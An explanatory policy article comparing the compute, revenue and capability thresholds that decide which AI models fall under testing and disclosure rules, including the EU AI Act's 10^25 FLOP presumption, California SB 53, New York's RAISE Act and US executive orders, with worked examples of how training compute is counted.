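# Compute, revenue and capability thresholds: which AI models must be tested before release

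## What a coverage threshold does

Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written rules about testing the most advanced AI models, and AI companies have signed pledges on the same subject. Each rule or pledge needs a coverage threshold, which is the condition a model or developer must meet for the rule or pledge to apply.

The same AI model can be above one law's threshold and below another's. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the kind that powers a chatbot. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Above that, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in the category of "systemic risk". Unless the developer rebuts that presumption, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and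 keep the model secure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The model is below that by a factor of more than three, so it is not a "frontier model" in California and creates no duties under SB 53. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between the two thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine AI rules and pledges.

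### Operations, models and developers

Both thresholds count floating-point operations, or FLOP (California's also includes operations on whole numbers). One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs fit the training data. Each adjustment takes a huge number of operations, and training compute is the total.

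That total is easy to confuse with a speed, because engineers also use the abbreviation for operations per second. CSIS mistakenly expands it that way when describing the legal thresholds. A thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would need about a year to train the example model, and ten thousand would need about five weeks, but the training compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases.

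The compute thresholds in both laws apply only to models that can do many different tasks. The AI Act's threshold covers general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as showing "significant generality" and able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. SB 53 covers foundation models, which are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as roughly equivalent. A model that only forecasts the weather would presumably fall outside both laws, however much compute went into it.

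"Frontier model" is a much looser term. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used "frontier" in its title. SB 53 has since defined the term with a numerical threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The US executive order of June 2026 uses "covered frontier model" for any model the National Security Agency designates because of its ability in cyber operations. A company could truthfully claim to build frontier models under one of these definitions and deny it under another.

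The one-year definition is a relative threshold, which changes as the field advances, while a figure like 10^26 stays the same until someone amends it. The EU combines the two. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it presumes that models above the fixed figure of 10^25 have them.

The duties always fall on a company or some other legal person, but the condition that triggers them may concern the model, the company or both. In the EU, the compute presumption depends only on the model, and the duties fall on its provider, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whatever the provider's size. Under SB 53, the company's revenue also matters. Suppose two firms train identical models at 2 × 10^26 operations, but only one, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million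 in revenue the year before. That firm is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The smaller firm must publish a much less detailed document, with items such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

### Why the rules rely on a proxy

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to anything above it. Many laws use thresholds. The Federal Reserve, for example, supervises US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. Risk rises gradually rather than jumping at the threshold, but a clear cutoff tells developers whether they have to hire evaluators and tells regulators which developers to contact.

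AI poses a further difficulty because testing is meant to reveal how dangerous a model is. If a law simply required tests of dangerous models, regulators would need the test results to determine which models it covered. Legislators therefore use a proxy that people can measure earlier and more easily. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, describes the 10^25 figure as a means of capturing the most advanced models, which are the ones the Act is meant to cover. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by actual capability, but they grant that proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies. They think this is partly why regulators so often use computing power, revenue or expenditure.

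A rule that relies on a proxy can cover a model or developer that does not pose the risk in question (over-inclusion) or miss one that does (under-inclusion). Brundage and colleagues call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives".

A rule based only on company size would be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Bommasani and colleagues warn that it could cover a very large firm from another industry that is merely exploring AI. It could also miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became hugely influential. Even Anthropic and OpenAI might have seemed like minor firms by head count when the California Report came out.

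Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous models. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of compute to train. When Newsom vetoed it, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted. Brundage and colleagues raise the related case of a system whose unusual training data gives it dangerous abilities in one area, though it scores poorly on general benchmarks. A threshold on total compute would probably not cover such a system.

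Lowering a threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but also more of the harmless ones. California's legislature was fairly open about accepting some under-inclusion for the time being. In its SB 53 findings, it said it aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, in which case new legislation may be necessary.

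Whether that trade-off is sensible depends largely on how burdensome the duty is. Covering too many developers does little harm if they only have to publish a few pages, but more if they have to undergo an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues worry that small startups unable to handle even a light audit might give up on launching a product. They suggest letting technically competent regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce false positives without moving the threshold. Exemptions would not help with dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers would not apply for one.

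### The California Report's classification

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure:

- **Developer-level** thresholds look at the company, for instance its head count or revenue. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs.
- **Cost-level** thresholds look at what went into the model: money, data, energy or compute. The counterpart in environmental law is a permit that a factory needs once its emissions reach 100 or 250 tons a year.
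- **Model-level** thresholds look at the finished model, above all at its test results, such as its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. US law on children's products works like this when it limits lead to 100 parts per million.
- **Impact-level** thresholds look at what happens after release, for instance how many commercial customers use the model. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

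Training compute and the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 are cost-level measures, while the revenue test in SB 53 is a developer-level measure.

They first advise picking the type of threshold that fits the rule's purpose. Company size suits a legislature that wants to shelter startups, test results suit one worried about misuse of a particular dangerous ability, and reach suits one worried about large-scale disruption. Practical considerations complicate the choice, and the report concentrates on three.

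Determination time is when the quantity becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute while still budgeting for the training run. Evaluation results exist only once there is a model to evaluate, and user numbers only after release. A threshold based on user numbers therefore cannot trigger a test before release, and one based on capability can do so only if somebody has already done some testing.

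Measurability concerns whether people agree on how to take the measurement. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, but which risk evaluations to trust remains an open question. External verifiability concerns whether anyone besides the developer can check the result. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and hardly any complied. Outsiders may be able to rerun a risk evaluation, but they would need some view into the data centres to check a compute figure, and they may have no way to observe the size of a training data set.

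No type of threshold does well on every count, so Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic developer-level thresholds and against relying on compute alone. If legislators use compute at all, they think it may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find the developers who deserve a closer look. They regard risk evaluations and downstream impact as promising but not yet practical enough.

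The warning about company size applies only partly to SB 53, which uses revenue just to narrow the group of developers that its compute threshold already covers. A bank that experiments with chatbots therefore stays outside the law, however high its revenue. The DeepSeek problem remains, because a small firm that trains a model above 10^26 operations escapes the heavier duties.

California has also written the three criteria into the statute. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple that determination is and whether others can verify it.

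### What "must be tested" can mean

The consequences of crossing a threshold vary even more than the thresholds do. People use "testing requirement" to mean a legal duty to evaluate a model, a duty to publish a developer's evaluation methods, or a voluntary offer to give a government early access to a model.

EU law requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation", using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, so the provider may do all this itself. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block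 market access* (2026).

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses third parties. The statute prescribes no particular test, so the rigour of the testing depends heavily on what the developer chose to promise. The developer must publish summaries of the results before or at release, so it can comply without any outsider seeing them in advance. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, while Illinois kept one in its SB 315.

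The US federal government relies on developers to offer early access to their models voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs officials to design a framework through which developers can find out whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model and, if it does, give the government access before release. The government does the testing, and developers can decline to take part. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) also have agreements with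 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, for evaluations before release.

The rules now in force therefore belong to different classes, and two rules can share a number without belonging to the same class. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the testing and reporting requirements that the order imposed until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adopted the same compute and revenue lines as SB 53, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, a year before enforcement began, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

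| Instrument | Type of trigger | Number | What it triggers | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duty to evaluate | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | Duty to publish | In force since January 2026 |
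| New York RAISE Act | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | Duty to publish | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Designation for cyber capabilities | None public | Voluntary early access | In force, participation voluntary |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Capability relative to the most advanced models | None | Company pledge to assess risks and publish a safety framework | Voluntary, signed May 2024 |
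| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Duty to test and report | Revoked January 2025 |

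## How training compute is counted

Whether a model is above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP depends on how its developer counts the training compute. Engineers usually estimate the total either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, give a formula for each method.

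### Two estimates of the same run

The formula that starts from the model suits dense transformers. The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Parameters are chiefly the model's weights. The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or fragments of words. With P parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is roughly:

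C ≈ 6 × P × D

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass calculates a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four.

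A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it, and a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation long texts require gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. If the 400-billion-parameter model activated 100 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

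The formula that starts from the hardware multiplies the number of chips (N) by the length of the run in seconds (L), the chips' peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. They spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation for language models.

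Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. If a company runs 10,000 such chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at an average of 35% of that speed, the training run uses about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. With 100,000 chips, the run uses about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. The smaller run would still fall between the two thresholds at 20% utilisation (1.6 × 10^25 FLOP) or 60% (4.7 × 10^25 FLOP).

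The compute total also depends on the number format. A chip typically does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission wants providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit could double the total on the same chips in the same 90 days.

The hardware estimate includes everything the chips did, but it cannot separate jobs that shared chips. The estimate from the model lets a developer assign operations to each stage of training, but outsiders can check it only if they know the architecture and the size of the data set, which companies often keep secret. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both.

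The European Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Close to a threshold, the choice of method can therefore determine whether a model is counted as above it. For example, the model formula might give 9.0 × 10^24 for a training run and the hardware formula 1.26 × 10^25. If the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, both estimates are within the permitted error, but only the second is above the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues had recommended that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 1.06 × 10^25, but the Commission did not adopt this approach.

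SB 53's definitions don't give a method for counting training compute or a margin of error. A developer in California whose estimates fall on both sides of 10^26 operations has to decide for itself which one to use.

### What goes into the total

Training has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. Developers also use models to write synthetic training data, and they abandon many experiments.

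Under SB 53, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, training compute includes only the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amendment that replaced the state's original law, uses the same wording.

Recital 111 in the preamble to the AI Act counts computation used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

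| Computation | Commission guidelines | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including samples the developer throws away | No explicit rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | No explicit rule |
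| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Training the separate models that score answers in reinforcement learning | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | No explicit rule |

The Commission counts the compute used for discarded samples but not for discarded experiments. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate all 100 to find the ten. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws the results away, none of the experiment's compute counts, because the model benefited only through what the staff learned.

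Synthetic data can add a lot to training compute. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is about two operations per parameter. If a 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them, generating them all takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the kept tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third as much.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data out of the total, because a developer can use the data for many models and auditors would struggle to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text at all, let alone which model wrote it. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting this compute. The Commission's compromise, which treats private and public data differently, has some odd results. On its face, a company that buys a private synthetic data set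 has to include the compute somebody else used to generate it. A company that publishes its own synthetic data can leave out the compute used to generate it.

It is unclear whether California's threshold also includes compute used to generate training data. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate attempts, so the compute spent producing them is hard to exclude. Compute spent generating synthetic text for pre-training is less clearly part of the "original training run". A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in training runs and another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate data would be above 10^26 by the Commission's method, but could argue that it is below 10^26 by California's.

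Neither approach counts the computation that a finished model spends answering its users.

### How post-training can take a model over a line

Post-training is all training after pre-training, mainly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company pre-trains a dense model with 140 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. The company then uses 1 × 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 and puts the model over the threshold. If each compute figure were ten times larger, post-training would take the model over the threshold in SB 53.

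Post-training makes up 20% of the total in this example, roughly the share Erben and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For Llama 3 405B, they guess that ordinary fine-tuning added only about 1%. They say that a year earlier they would not have expected a share as high as DeepSeek's, and that most developers publish too little for anyone to know what is typical. If post-training is 20% of the total, any pre-training run above 8 × 10^24 operations ends up over the EU's threshold, and at 50% any run above 5 × 10^24 does.

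A model can also cross a compute threshold after its release. The European Commission regards everything a provider does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run as part of its lifecycle, so a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's total compute as it issues updates. This is a broad reading of recital 111, which is about computation before deployment. SB 53 has no cut-off at release either, since it includes "any subsequent" fine-tuning.

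Combining models also complicates the count. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, joined into one mixture-of-experts model, should count as 10^26. They prefer to count only the largest, because joining trained models mostly exploits abilities they already have, though they concede that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights. Under its rule, ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 operations each could be combined into one that counts as 2 × 10^25 and exceeds the 10^25 threshold, even though each model alone is well below it.

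### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Companies often publish a model's weights, and others fine-tune them to get nearly all of the model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data. A rule that counts only the computation used for fine-tuning will almost never cover the company doing it, while a rule that also counts the original training could place a frontier developer's duties on a startup that spent a few thousand dollars.

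Under the Commission's approach, a company that changes another provider's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a third of that is 4 × 10^25. A startup that fine-tunes this model with 5 × 10^24 operations takes on no provider duties. A company that uses 5 × 10^25 becomes a provider, and its model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities because the original was in the systemic-risk category. So under the Commission's test, a fine-tuned model gets the original's abilities with very little additional compute, but the company that fine-tuned it takes on the duties only if it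 uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

The Commission chose a fraction because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same amount of data, so a fixed number would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. The Commission justifies the duties by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the risk. This implies that the original provider should have allowed for smaller modifications in its own assessment. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test for now and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

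If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23. The startup that used 5 × 10^24 would then be a provider, with heavier duties for the same work, because the original developer did not disclose its training compute.

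Who does the fine-tuning also matters for models just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the original provider adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold. If another company does the same fine-tuning, it adds less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider and nobody has to assess the new model as one with systemic risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the Commission says that who controls the weights may be an important factor in deciding whose modification it is.

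In Counsel Stack's text of SB 53, the definition of a frontier model adds fine-tuning compute to that of the original run, so any adapted copy of a 1.2 × 10^26 model would seem to be a frontier model too. But the duties fall on frontier developers, which the statute defines by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The startup used 5 × 10^24, and even the richer company used only 5 × 10^25. Neither is probably a frontier developer, so neither would have these duties even if its adapted model is a frontier model.

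SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* treats a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains that the July 2024 version classed copies below that threshold as "covered model derivatives" and, as with covered models, banned their commercial or public release if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

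SB 1047 therefore came much closer than the current laws to making duties follow a model's abilities. Its threshold was also fixed, while the Commission's is a fraction of the original model's training compute and so rises with it. For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the two thresholds are similar, at 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. For an original trained with ten times as much compute, SB 1047's threshold would still be 3 × 10^25, while the Commission's would be 4 × 10^26.

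### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the parent or teacher. This passes on abilities without copying weights. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The extra training used about 2% of the original compute. They add that models this small seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so a good score on one test is weak evidence that a small model has gained all of its parent's abilities.

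When a model is trained on text generated by a larger "teacher" model, the compute count leaves out most of the compute spent on the teacher. Suppose a company trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which come from a 400-billion-parameter teacher. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the teacher's text takes another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which counts in the EU if the data is private. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher does not count, because the European Commission expressly excludes the training of parent models.

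In the EU, whether a distilled model carries systemic-risk duties can depend on who made the teacher model. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later development work as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a provider that distils its own systemic-risk model into a cheaper version still owes systemic-risk duties for the small one. A competitor that distils the same teacher through its public interface gets a new model with a low compute total. The competitor would owe systemic-risk duties only if the new model's capabilities actually matched those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designated it.

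New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models in the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. The second was any model that a developer made by distilling a model of the first kind, if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

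The distillation clause would have covered few companies that distilled someone else's model, because the duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would mainly have applied to the small models that the largest companies distilled from their own, much as the Commission's lifecycle rule does.

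The March 2026 amendments removed both the dollar-cost threshold and the distillation clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). There is a practical case for dropping the distillation clause. Chatbot text is all over the internet, so a developer might train on a larger model's output without knowing it, and someone would have to test both models to find out whether their capabilities were similar. However, a cheap distilled model now has no special status in either state. A lawyer could argue that distillation is one of the "other material modifications" that add to the training compute total, but distillation produces a separate model instead of modifying the old one. That argument is also harder to win in New York because the state deleted an explicit clause.

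### Who does the counting

Under each of these laws, the developer calculates the figures itself. A provider above the EU's compute threshold must send the Commission its own estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it reached the number. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. For the dollar tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the developer made its own reasonable assessment of the cost.

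The state laws now require less disclosure. Training compute is not among the seven items that a developer's transparency report must include under the amended New York State Senate text. New York's new oversight office may request more in the disclosure statements that large frontier developers must file, but a developer that concludes its model is just below 10^26 has no reason to file anything, so the state would probably never see the calculation.

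*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported figures. The arrangements also provided no way to tell whether developers had disclosed all relevant training runs or had avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting training across reporting boundaries.

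Regulators could still catch a badly wrong figure. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware estimate with the model estimate, asking cloud companies for their usage records and protecting employees who report violations. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though this would wrongly flag honestly reported distilled models, which are designed to do so. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

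Some of the data needed for checks already exists. Cloud companies keep billing records of which chips each customer used and for how long, and Ansari considers this kind of monitoring possible today. But each provider's records cover only its own customers and leave out companies that own their data centres. Nvidia's H100 chips have counters for floating-point operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, and another four years to get them into wide enough use.

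## The EU presumption at 10^25 operations

The AI Act's legal test is a model's capability, and the threshold of 10^25 training operations mainly determines who has to produce the evidence. A developer that exceeds the threshold therefore learns little about its model beyond its legal position in the EU.

### Why a presumption differs from a definition

Article 51, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. A separate paragraph of Article 51 uses the threshold of 10^25 operations as grounds for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities.

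Under the AI Act, training compute above 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class, but a weak model above that threshold can be excluded and a strong model below it can be included. California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs.

The European Commission expressly rejects a fixed level of capability in its guidelines, so the capability test becomes harder to meet as the leading models improve. The compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 operations, so the presumption covers more and more models that would not meet that test.

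Interpretations differ on whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the systemic-risk class. Article 3 separately defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. The legal analysis *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the two definitions together, so that a model needs both the capabilities and a systemic risk in this sense. The Commission considers that a model enters the class as soon as it has the capabilities, and leaves it to the provider to argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk. The two readings would usually give the same result, but they differ over who has to prove whether a very capable model that looks harmless poses a systemic risk.

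### From the first estimate to a decision

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The reason for the second part, according to Recital 112 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), is that training takes a lot of planning and companies set aside the computing power in advance, so they know early whether they will reach the threshold.

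The Commission infers that providers should estimate their training compute before the large pre-training run begins. A company that concludes on March 1 that it will exceed 10^25 operations has until March 15 to notify, possibly months before it has a model to test. A company whose first estimate is 8 × 10^24 does not have to notify yet. If it decides in June to add enough reinforcement learning to reach 1.1 × 10^25, the two weeks start then.

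The notification isn't an application for a licence, and nothing in Article 52 makes training or release wait for a reply.

The company may send arguments against the classification with its notification. It can argue that the model does not, or will not, match the capabilities of the most advanced models, or it can concede the capabilities and argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The Commission does not let the company support the second argument with safety measures it has taken or plans to take. It reasons that a model that needs safeguards still presents the risk, and that the safeguards belong in the provider's compliance work.

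The Commission expects providers to support the argument about capabilities with benchmark results, either actual or forecast. Providers can forecast results by scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how they selected the data, the training techniques, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once.

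Under Article 52, the provider presents its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts, when the company has only forecasts. Neither the article nor the guidelines mention a second round of arguments once benchmark results are in. A company that expects a mediocre model might therefore get its best evidence too late.

The Commission decides whether a provider has rebutted the presumption, and the provider bears the burden of proof. The provider's arguments must be substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations has an easier case than one whose model used 9 × 10^25. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider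 a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps.

The company's duties don't wait for the decision:

| Situation | When the systemic-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| The Commission is still considering the arguments | From the moment the model meets the condition |
| The Commission rejects the arguments | From the moment the model met the condition |
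| The Commission accepts the arguments | Until it informs the provider of its decision |
| The Commission designates the model as equivalent to the most advanced | From the moment it informs the provider |
| The provider failed to notify and the Commission designates the model | From the moment the model met the condition, with a possible fine |

After a successful rebuttal, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for instance because further training makes the model much better than forecast. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also reopen the case if the original information was misleading or seriously incomplete.

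Under Article 52, only a provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment to have it removed from the class. The provider can ask six months after designation, and again six months after any refusal, and must give new and detailed reasons. A company whose model crossed 10^25 operations and whose rebuttal failed has no equivalent procedure, even though newer models may since have far surpassed its own.

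Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no official list, notification or rebuttal decision appears to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strictly the Commission applies "manifestly", or whether any company has tried to rebut the presumption.

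### Testing duties and their timing

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, but sets no deadline for finishing. The Commission's guidelines call for continuous risk assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and "before key decisions".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to demonstrate compliance, is more specific. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable before it places the model on the EU market. It reports this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time of release. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim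 one. The tests therefore come before release, but regulators may see the full results only afterwards, and they don't approve the release.

The chapter also requires a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company manages these risks. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code specifies much of the structure of these frameworks, such as measurable risk tiers and unacceptable-risk thresholds, but gives too little guidance on making them work in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) tries to fill one gap with a checklist for deciding who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk.

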